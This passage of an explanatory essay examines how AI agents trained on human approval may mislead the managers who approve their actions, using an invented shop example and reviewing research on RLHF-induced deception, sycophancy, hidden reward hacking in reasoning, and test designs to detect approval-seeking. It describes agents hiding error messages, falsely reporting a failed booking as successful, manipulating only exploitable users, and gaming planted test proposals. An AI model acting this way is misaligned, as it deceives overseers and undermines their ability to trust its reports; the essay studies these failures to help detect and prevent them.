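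Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw but stayed well above zero for published ones, because the experiment was designed so that publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6.

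That kind of error may be welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so the system presumably never has to withhold a real answer.

The shop could use such an oracle to fill in the line of its form about risk. To score an erased estimate, someone would have to carry out the change. Since nobody has approved it, they would have to use a copy of the system, and the score could be wrong if the copy behaves differently from the original. When a danger is rare, an honest estimate also scores only slightly better than an understated one. Under a common scoring rule, the squared error, an oracle that knows the risk is 5% and reports 1% loses an average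 of only 0.0016 points more than if it had reported 5%, on a scale where the worst answer loses 1 point. Training might need many erasures to pick up a difference that small, and if one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

The larger limit is that an oracle that answers as if no one will read it has no incentive to be clear. The design suits questions with a measurable answer, such as the chance of losing a day's orders, but does little to improve an explanation of why the change is risky. The oracle also has to be separate from the shop's agent, which is scored on completing changes and so still needs the manager's approval.

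### Penalizing every change in values

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define corrigibility mathematically in 2024. He needed a way to tell good changes in a person's values from manipulation and didn't have one. As a stopgap, he penalized both. His formula was

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

where empowerment is how much the AI increases the person's power compared with doing nothing, and similarity compares the person's likely values with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. It runs from 1 for identical values to 0 for no overlap.

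In a made-up example, a full account of what happened to another shop that lost its orders gives the manager 10 units of extra power, but it also makes the manager care more about such losses, which lowers similarity to 0.6. The account scores 10 × 0.6 = 6. A vaguer account that gives 7 units and leaves similarity at 0.95 scores 7 × 0.95 = 6.65, so the agent sends the vaguer one. Harms had warned that the penalty would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that Harms had understated the problem. After Harms replied, Byrnes allowed that his objection might be an overstatement.

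The penalty can also stop an AI from protecting people. If a salesman would change the manager's values when the AI does nothing, an AI that blocks him moves those values away from the baseline. A commenter raised this problem, and Harms agreed, adding that in an extreme case the AI might change the manager's values itself, as the salesman would have. Comparing values over a single moment, as if the AI had frozen for one minute, would avoid some of this. Another commenter suggested allowing the AI as much influence as an instruction normally involves, so that a request to teach someone philosophy would permit more influence than most requests. Harms liked the idea, but worried that an AI might use its allowance to let a propagandist change the person's values in exchange for resources.

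The similarity term protects the manager's values but not their beliefs, so it would allow the explanation "routine maintenance", which misleads the manager about the risk without changing what they care about. The empowerment term was meant to cover such cases. In Harms's example, an AI makes everyone order pizza, whatever they want to eat, because pizza is the easiest thing for it to provide. The people have no power because their orders no longer depend on their values. Similarly, an agent that gets a yes from nearly every manager, whatever they care about, leaves them very little power. The term is attractive because it would penalize the agent for weakening the link between the manager's values and the answer, without anyone having to specify the right answer.

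Harms has since told readers to treat the formula as a cautionary tale. It measures power as how good the outcome is by a person's values when their action reflects those values, minus how good it is when the action comes from some other set of values. An AI can raise the score by making the subtracted term terrible, and Harms found that it could do so by ruining the world whenever people's actions match their real values, which is nearly always. The error is in the measure of power, so protecting the link between values and decisions may still be a sound idea. According to Wilbin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed his wider proposal to train AI for corrigibility alone.

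### Caring about understanding but not the verdict

Byrnes thinks an AI with no stake in what people end up wanting has many advantages, but he doubts it could explain anything new and unintuitive. Working out how to clear up a listener's confusion already involves planning to bring about a particular state of mind, and an AI that doesn't care what its listeners end up believing may produce incomprehensible or useless text. An AI that does care about their beliefs also affects what they want, because desires depend partly on beliefs.

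A designer could reward an AI for the manager's understanding of a change and not for the manager's approval. This is at least coherent in the diagrams that Farquhar and colleagues use. The designer adds an arrow from the manager's understanding to the agent's score, then cuts the other route, which runs from understanding through the decision and the database to the score. Suppose two explanations each enable managers to answer 85% of the test questions, but one gets 60% approval and the other 75%. An approval-seeking agent sends the second. The redesigned agent scores the same with either, so it has no incentive to choose the one that wins more approvals.

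The AI will still put great effort into explaining, and its standard for understanding may include a view on the right answer. For example, whether the manager "really understands" how much a slow checkout harms customers depends partly on how much weight that harm deserves. An AI that thinks the manager takes the harm too lightly will keep explaining until the manager's view changes, and will count that as success.

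One commenter on corrigibility described how this could go wrong even if the AI is honest. An AI sincerely offers to set out the most important arguments for and against a moral claim. But it overrates certain kinds of argument, and making its arguments easy to understand also makes them very convincing. The user asks plenty of questions, gets honest answers, finds nothing wrong, and ends up believing something false.

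The reply therefore works best when someone other than the agent can supply the answers in advance, as with most facts about a database change. Byrnes considers a much harder case, where an AI discovers something important about making advanced AI safe and has to explain it to people. Nobody could supply the answers in advance there, so people's understanding would be judged by the AI's own view of the truth.

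### When every explanation is acceptable

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be dangerous to give an AI, described a thought experiment in which a team of designers has definitions of unacceptable influence and acceptable explanation. Their AI sincerely avoids unacceptable influence and explains things only in acceptable ways, as the team defines them. It will help bring about an outcome only if all the designers are fully informed and agree to it.

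The team first applies this method to an AI with a limited job, which includes preventing other AI projects, and the method works perfectly. They then apply it to an AI built around a particular idea of what would be best for humanity. They can't calculate what that idea leads to, and aren't sure they would want it. By the time the AI works it out, it is clever enough to convince them, using only acceptable explanations, that they have a duty to bring the outcome about. When it tells them what has happened, they remain convinced and go ahead, and the result is far worse than human extinction.

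A commenter objected that an AI which wants a particular outcome isn't corrigible. Cederborg agreed, and said the designers were fooled because their method had worked before. He then gave a version in which a single AI assistant wants no particular outcome. When the designers ask it to shut down all hardware that could run a powerful AI, it points out that human brains might count. They already know why they want the hardware off, so it mainly has to explain the consequences. But when one of them asks about a proposed goal for AI that is also a moral theory, it has to explain the reasons for the theory too. It keeps explaining until they "understand", and by then they feel obliged to act on the theory whatever the result.

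The second version matters more here because its assistant has no interest in the answer, yet the outcome is just as bad. It shows that a definition of acceptable explanation can work on every subject the designers have tried and still fail on a new one, because it relies on assumptions that nobody noticed. If a definition had worked for years on database changes, that would be weak evidence that it would work for an agent that advises the shop's owners on what the business is for.

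Cederborg stipulates that this definition has a flaw and says the designers could realistically have understood explanation well enough to avoid it, so the thought experiment doesn't show that every definition must fail. He also assumes that words alone can give a whole team a moral conviction that survives full disclosure. Readers have to accept that the outcome is terrible even though fully informed people endorse it, which requires a standard other than informed approval. Cederborg doesn't argue that any of this is likely, and he tentatively guesses that progress on corrigibility would still make such disasters less probable.

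Christiano has suggested why a definition might not need to be exact. In the discussion below *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he imagined an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning. Its owner will rate it fairly well if it admits this and badly if it hides the damage clumsily. A perfect cover-up gets the best rating, because the owner never finds out. Badly rated behaviour therefore forms a wide gap between honesty and successful deception, and a designer could draw the line almost anywhere in it. Christiano did not think anyone had a reliable way to exploit this gap in training. The gap also depends on people noticing small failures and objecting to them, and Cederborg's designers see nothing to object to once they are convinced.

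## Training a model to explain without seeking approval

Developers train most language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People can only judge what they see, so this training rewards answers for looking good and can select for approval even if nobody intends it to.

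The shop's invented approval rates show how fast this could happen. Suppose the agent initially sends each of the four explanations a quarter of the time. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies an explanation's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After ten rounds, the agent opens with the faster checkout 52% of the time and with the risk only 0.5% of the time.

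Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, seems to grow in a similar way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some forms of it get stronger after RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarizes a mathematical account by Shapira and colleagues, in which the reward model learns to treat agreement as a mark of quality if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to earn higher rewards. Training then amplifies the agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* adds that no amount of preference data can cure this. That claim is probably too strong when raters can check the answer, but a manager who judges a database change from its description usually can't check it.

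### When half-hearted concealment pays

Christiano's story of the broken vase gives some reason to hope that training on ratings could still keep a model honest. A perfect cover-up would get the best ratings, but clumsy concealment gets worse ratings than honesty, so a model that learns in small steps might never learn to cover up perfectly.

Whether honesty earns more than concealment depends on how often the owner catches a half-hearted attempt to conceal. Suppose an honest report earns 6 points out of 10, concealment that the owner discovers earns 1, and concealment that the owner misses earns 9. If the owner discovers concealment with probability *d*, it earns 9 − 8*d* on average, which is more than the honest report earns whenever *d* is below 3/8.

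Most owners would catch a clumsy vase-hider more often than that. But few managers would notice if the agent moved its mention of the risk from the first line of its explanation to the fourth, and those who did could hardly call it a cover-up. Moving it further down would be just as hard to object to. An agent can therefore go from a clear explanation to a misleading one in small steps that each raise its ratings, without crossing the gap that Christiano described.

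### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when raters see only part of what an AI does. Let *G* be the real value of the AI's work, and *G*obs the value that a rater estimates from what they can see. RLHF favours whatever behaviour has the highest average *G*obs. A rater's overestimate is max(0, *G*obs − *G*), and their underestimate is max(0, *G* − *G*obs). Lang and colleagues compare the trained model with one that would really be best for the rater, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

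- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained model's work by more, on average, and its work looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained model's work by less, on average, but its work is really worse.

In an interview that Filan published as *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping debris under the couch is deceptive inflation. Repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see work going on is overjustification, because it wastes time and interrupts their television.

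Suppose the shop's agent must copy the day's orders before it changes the database, and the manager rates its work from a log. A successful copy is worth 10 units to the shop, a failed one is worth −5, and half of all attempts succeed. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure harder to repair and lowers its value to −6. When the log has no record of the copy, the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The manager therefore rates a hidden failure at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

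| | Real average value | Manager's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent hides errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide errors. The agent would stop benefiting from hiding them only if the manager believed that a log showing no errors had at least a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure.

Overjustification can happen when the manager can't see that the agent succeeded. Suppose the log normally shows nothing after a successful copy, and the manager, seeing nothing, thinks the agent is equally likely to have succeeded or done nothing. Work worth 10 then looks as if it is worth 5. The agent could instead send a twelve-page record that proves its success but takes the manager time worth 3 to read. The work is now worth only 7, but the manager can see its full value, so the rating goes up while the shop loses 3.

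Lang and colleagues prove that a model that is best by the raters' estimates but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any model that is best in reality but not by their estimates. They assume that what raters see depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

The definitions don't refer to what the AI intends or knows. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, so that they would cover behaviour learned by trial and error. They therefore apply to explanations biased by training, where definitions that require a manipulator with an aim are hard to apply. But they make deception depend partly on how well the rater reasons. Emmons considered a robot that opens a refrigerator in front of someone who wrongly concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He thought the definition made most sense for behaviour that training had selected,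 since RLHF wouldn't reinforce opening refrigerators unless people rated the robot highly for it.

Filan also suggested that someone who worries about what an AI is doing might welcome overjustification. A shop that distrusts its agent might gladly give up 3 units for proof that the orders are safe.

In their theory, Lang and colleagues assume that the AI affects what raters see only by changing the world. They set aside the case where it tells raters directly how things went. That case matters for approvals, because the shop's agent writes the account that the manager reads and so has a much easier way to raise the manager's estimate than changing the world.

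A developer could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF taught the wrong behaviour, Lang and colleagues gave the learning system an exact model of how the simulated rater interpreted each log. The system then learned the best behaviour in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. To do the same for the shop, a developer would need to know what each manager assumes when an explanation doesn't mention a risk.

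### What raters and users taught models in experiments

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on real raters. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although it was hardly more likely to be correct.

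| Task | Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

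Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not tell which answers were right. The model in training received stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them, so it could only learn to make its answers sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used general preferences with a newer model, and gave the whole stories to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards for worse answers.

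They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the original study had also cut about a third of its programming problems short. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly ordinary RLHF leads models to act on it.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the missing stories as realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. This is a weak defence of a paper that presented its training as standard practice, but it fits the approval step rather well, since a manager who can't read the database is much like a reward model without the story. The remaining difference is that the shop's agent can usually read the database. Neither team tested the closest match to the shop, which would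 pair a model that could find the right answer with a reward model that could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the paid raters of ordinary RLHF from a product's users, and note that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. An approver is closer to a user, because the manager wants a faster checkout and has other things to do, while a paid rater's job is to find the better answer.

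Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather.

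In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use, and only some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. Even when just 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. An agent trained on approvals from fifty managers could similarly learn to put risks at the end of its explanations only for the one manager who never reads that far.

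Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, under instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. It shows that training can produce manipulation when such users exist, but not how many real users or managers are like that.

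### Penalizing what the model writes

Google's experience with its Gemini models suggests that penalizing a sentence like "managers approve this more often when the speed comes first" in the agent's reasoning could backfire.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts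 increased about fourfold.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's explanation that the model stopped mentioning hacking because its reasoning was penalized directly.

The reasoning isn't always a reliable guide even without such a penalty. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately before answering, the models mostly produced justifications for whatever training had rewarded, even though they had never been trained on that reasoning. So the shop's developer should read the agent's reasoning for clues, but change the reward for the explanation.

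### Explanations that help a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded a model for solutions to school mathematics problems, with known answers, that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. A "helpful" prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the verifier learned from both kinds of solution, so it was harder to fool in the next round.

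As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This suggests the helpful prover learned a style that made solutions easier to check, rather than one that made everything look right. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness alone, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. But training for clarity also meant that the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness.

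In the shop example, a sneaky copy of the agent would write the best case it could for harmful database changes. A checker would learn to tell these cases from honest ones for good changes, and the real agent would earn its reward by making the two easier to tell apart. The phrase "routine maintenance" should then stop helping the agent, because the sneaky copy would use it just as often and the checker would learn to ignore it.

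But the helpful prover is still rewarded for winning approval, though only when it is right. A mathematics problem has an answer key, but the shop would have to test changes on a copy of its systems to learn which are good. If the tests miss a type of failure, the game will reward convincing explanations of changes that fail in that way. The shop would also have to keep the sneaky prover away from its managers, because that model has been trained to deceive people.

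Debate adds an opponent when the human decides, as well as in training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. An agent that seeks approval may therefore do less harm if a second system argues against approval. But the manager would have to read both sides, and the opponent would need the same access to the facts as the agent.

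### A reward based on planted proposals

The developer could also reward the agent for how well the manager decides. Someone prepares proposals that are known to be good or bad and mixes them into the manager's queue, with a block that stops the bad ones from running. The agent has to explain each of them as if it were its own. Its reward is

*R* = ½ P(yes | good) + ½ P(no | bad).

When half the proposals are good, an explanation that makes every proposal ten percentage points more likely to be approved raises *R* by five points through the good proposals and lowers it by five through the bad ones, so approval itself isn't rewarded. In the earlier invented example, plain explanations got approval for 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, which gives *R* = 0.80. Persuasive explanations got approval for 98% of good changes and 80% of bad ones, which gives *R* = 0.59. Approving everything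 would give *R* = 0.50.

The agent can game this reward if it can recognize the planted proposals. Suppose it spots 90% of the planted bad ones, perhaps because their faults are a little too neat. It explains those plainly, and the manager approves 20% of them. It explains everything else persuasively, so the manager approves 98% of the good proposals and 80% of the bad ones it failed to spot. The manager therefore approves 26% of the planted bad proposals, and *R* = ½(0.98 + 0.74) = 0.86. This is higher than the honest agent's 0.80, although the manager will still approve 80% of the agent's own bad proposals.

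Even if the agent cannot tell which proposals someone planted, it can pass on its own verdict if it can judge which are bad. It might begin explanations of good changes with "Recommended" and of bad ones with "Proposed". Managers would soon learn to follow the first word, and *R* would approach 1 even if they understood none of the changes. Approval exists for the cases where the agent is wrong about its own proposal, and in those cases it would sincerely write "Recommended" and mislead the managers.

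The best planted proposals are therefore ones that the agent misjudged, such as past changes that it rated as safe but that later failed. Because the agent doesn't know the right verdict, it can't just tell the manager, and can only earn the reward by presenting test results, doubts and records that might help the manager spot what it missed. Such cases are scarce, and a better agent produces fewer of them.

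The mix of proposals also matters because the manager is likely to read more carefully when half the queue is bad than when 5% is. Training on a queue that is half bad may therefore produce explanations that work only for an alert reader. A developer could make bad proposals rarer and still give them half the weight, but would then need many more decisions to get the same information. If one proposal in twenty is bad, collecting 500 decisions about bad proposals takes 10,000 requests.

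### Written principles

No reward of this kind covers every conversation a model will have, so developers also write principles for how they want it to behave. They teach the model these principles by, for example, training it on documents about them and grading its answers against them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. The constitution describes influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing" as a warning sign. Claude should also not deceive or manipulate the people who oversee it, and should volunteer information that matters for safety. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, through means such as "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Under the Spec, agents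 should also keep their side effects small and tell the user about them.

Both documents address the shop's problem more directly than a ban on lying does. Under Anthropic's test, an agent that planned to open with the faster checkout would have to be willing to tell the manager, "I put this first because it gets more approvals," and few agents could comfortably write that. But an agent cannot disclose an influence it doesn't know about, so the test would miss a habit picked up in training. The Model Spec's rule against a model pursuing its own agenda may not cover a template that the product team chose. Giannouris and colleagues found that current models, including some from OpenAI, moved favourable facts forward when they wrote for an institution with a goal. Those models were arguably serving the institution's agenda, so the result may show a gap in the rule rather than a breach of it.

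Principles help a model with new kinds of request only if what it learns from them carries over. "Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) gives the more hopeful evidence. In experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

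However, Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". It adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues compared kinds of training and found that some carry over further than others, while Lindsey described how such efforts usually turn out. The experiments are better evidence that teaching a model reasons works better than drilling it on examples. Lindsey's statement is a broad judgement rather than a single result, but it is more recent and comes from the same company, which has little to gain by understating its success.

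The comparison suggests training the shop's agent on why a manager needs to hear about the risk, as well as on a hundred corrected database requests. It is much weaker evidence that this training will be enough. A fictional dilemma usually makes it obvious that something is at stake, but choosing which true sentence to put first seldom looks like an ethical choice, so a model could behave perfectly in every dilemma and still describe a risky request as "routine maintenance".

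## Testing whether explanations are aimed at approval

A developer who has trained the shop's agent to inform the manager still has to check whether the training worked. The approval rate isn't enough to tell, because an agent with good proposals should get most of them approved. The sign of approval-seeking is that the agent's explanations change to fit whatever gets approved, and the approver's need for information doesn't fully account for the change.

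The four designs below are proposed ways to detect such changes. No published study seems to have run any of them in full, though for most of them researchers have run parts or similar but simpler experiments.

| Design | What the tester varies | What the tester counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison | The explanation | Approvals of good and of bad proposals | Run, but without explanations by an agent seeking approval |
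| Change of stakes | Whether the agent needs a yes | Missing facts, and the order of the rest | Run in part, on summaries and false statements |
| Change of approver | The approver's known biases | Wording that follows the biases | Proposal only |
| Later check | How much the approver knows | Reversed decisions | Tried only with an AI as supervisor |

### The same proposals with different explanations

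The randomized comparison measures how explanations affect people. Someone other than the agent collects proposals and determines which are good, perhaps by running each on a copy of the shop's systems. A manager is then randomly shown the action alone, the fixed form, or an explanation the agent writes freely.

The tester counts right approvals and false approvals separately, because an explanation that scared managers into refusing everything would produce no false approvals. If the free explanation raises only right approvals, it helps managers tell good proposals from bad. If it raises both by about the same amount, it mostly makes managers more likely to approve.

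Hossain and colleagues came close to this test with their four approval screens, and they counted the two kinds of approval separately for the same reason. Their short description resembles having no explanation, and their organized screen resembles a fixed form. They did not include a free-form explanation from an agent trying to get approval.

The fixed form matters as a baseline because people approve many bad actions without any persuasion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group reviewed 18 actions one at a time, with prompts that described each action and recommended nothing. They approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

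### How many decisions the comparison needs

Suppose managers approve 20% of bad proposals when they see the form, and the tester wants to notice if the free explanation raises this to 30%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is then

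*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Smaller differences take more decisions to detect, and a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 per group. The formula allows for a change in either direction, which is sensible because attempts to improve reliance helped in seven of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed and hurt in five.

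All 290 decisions have to be about bad proposals, so each group needs 580 requests if half the proposals are bad and 5,800 if one in twenty is.

The decisions also have to be independent, and several decisions by one person are not. A manager who never reads past the first line will probably approve most of the bad proposals they see, so their sixth yes adds little to what the first one showed. If each person makes *m* decisions, and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are on a scale from 0 to 1, the tester has to multiply the sample by

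1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With six bad proposals per manager and ρ = 0.2, this doubles the requirement to 580 decisions per group, or about 97 managers. If each manager's decisions were all alike, the tester would need 290 managers per group, however many proposals each one judged.

Repeating the same proposals causes a similar problem. One well-disguised proposal might fool nearly everyone, so 300 decisions about three proposals mostly show how deceptive those three were. Hossain and colleagues allowed for both problems by estimating how lenient each person was and how misleading each type of scenario was, but their sample was still small. For each screen, 20 people made a total of 120 decisions about unsafe requests. Reliably detecting the observed difference between the log and the organized screen would take about 455 independent decisions per screen.

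A company might instead want to show that its agent's explanations do no harm, but finding no difference in a small sample doesn't show that. To rule out a rise of more than five percentage points when the true rate is 20% in both groups, the company would need about 790 independent decisions per group. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the approval rate for safe requests was only 1.7 points lower with the organized screen than with the log, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of ten points.

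### Changing whether the agent needs a yes

The randomized comparison can show that false approvals rose, but not why. An agent that sincerely overrates its own proposals could have the same effect on managers as one that chooses its words to win their approval.

To separate these cases, the tester can have the model explain the same database change twice, from the same records. In one version, the model needs the manager's approval before it can act. In the other, the shop has already authorized the change and the manager only wants to know about it. Someone lists the material facts beforehand. The tester deletes phrases that would reveal the version, such as "may I go ahead?". Judges who don't know which version they are reading then record which facts are missing, how precisely the others are stated, and where each appears.

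A request might differ from a report for innocent reasons. It might be shorter, for example, because the manager is waiting to decide. But shortening should remove good news and bad news alike, so the tester should compare how much of each was left out.

| | When the agent needs a yes | When it only reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable facts left out | 30% | 12% |
| Favourable facts left out | 8% | 10% |

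If the model were only writing shorter explanations, both rows would have risen. Here it omits only the unfavourable facts more often, which suggests that it is adjusting its explanation to get approval. A further version of the test, in which the agent's score rises if the manager refuses, would make the evidence stronger. If the model then moves the risk to the top of the explanation, it is writing to get whichever answer raises its score.

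Giannouris and colleagues have come closest to this test so far. They compared neutral summaries with summaries for an institution and found changes in order but hardly any in what was omitted. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a similar pairing to detect lies. They wrote 1,500 examples in which a model has a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it believed. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answers.

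Among ten well-known models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more factual knowledge but were not more honest. These models are now old. The benchmark also deliberately excludes omissions, so an agent that wrote "routine maintenance" and left out the one-hour limit would count as honest.

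In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) use the comparison to correct a model's reports. Their reference is the report the model gives when its incentive is neutral. They adjust the model's internal activity so that its report still changes in response to real evidence but not to pressure. They applied this to whether models stick to their answers and how confident they sound, which is simpler than deciding which risks to mention.

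*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback made models more likely to mislead people with true statements, and that describing a task as work for a principal encouraged some kinds of misleading answer. Both versions of the test should therefore describe the agent's principal in the same words and differ only in whether the agent needs permission.

A serious weakness of changing the stakes is that it misses habits the model shows whatever the stakes are. A model that learned in training to put every risk near the end will do so in both versions, and so will a model that fills in a template. The judges will find no change, even though managers are still approving bad proposals. The randomized comparison would detect that harm, so a developer needs both tests.

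### Changing who the approver is

In this test, the tester keeps the action and the stakes the same and varies what the agent knows about the manager. The wording should change with the manager's knowledge, since an operations manager may need to be told what a backup is and a database engineer does not. The agent shouldn't adjust the wording to suit a bias that has nothing to do with what the manager needs to know.

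Suppose two managers have the same job and training. Past decisions show that one approves almost anything that mentions customers, and the other almost anything that mentions savings. If the agent stresses customers to one and savings to the other, only the biases can explain the difference. It is better to give the agent a record of those decisions than to describe the biases, because an agent in real use would learn about its managers from such records, and a description could look like a test.

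Many traits are harder to classify. The manager who lost orders last spring may overreact to small risks, but under the reasoning in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, that history is also a reason to mention them. If a manager stops reading after two lines, the agent could put the risk in line one so that the manager sees it, or in line five so that the manager misses it. The judges should therefore agree beforehand which changes would help each reader, and score whether the agent made the risk easier or harder to notice.

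Even then, people will dispute some results. Suppose an agent mentions the backup first because this manager refuses anything that opens with a risk. The agent would fail the test, but someone who defends benevolent persuasion would call that a false alarm.

The closest evidence comes from the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which the model encouraged harmful habits only in the simulated users who rewarded it. The experiment doesn't show how often agents that seek approval for actions exploit their approvers in this way.

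### Asking again with all the facts

The later check uses the shop's own past requests. Someone other than the agent collects all the material facts about a sample of them, including some that managers refused. The managers then decide again. They must not know what happened after their first decision, because few people will approve a request again if they know that the orders were lost.

People also change their minds for no good reason, so half the managers should only reread the original explanation. Suppose managers reverse 6 of every 100 approvals after rereading, and 24 of every 100 after seeing all the facts. Then about 18 reversals per 100 approvals are due to the missing facts. Some managers may defend their earlier answer out of pride, so it would help to also show part of the sample to colleagues who have never seen the requests.

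It is also useful to check whether full information reverses any refusals. If the agent is merely careless about what it includes, full information should reverse some refusals as well as some approvals. If it selects facts to win approval, nearly all the reversals should be of approvals. This isn't conclusive, because a careless agent may mostly forget to mention risks.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much coding agents' reports leave out by asking AI readers 4,799 questions about the agents' work on 37 tasks. Readers who had only the reports got 52.0% right, compared with 92.7% for readers who had the full record and 93.6% for the agents themselves when asked directly. In one case, an agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error for some users, but readers could not have learned from its reports when this would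 happen.

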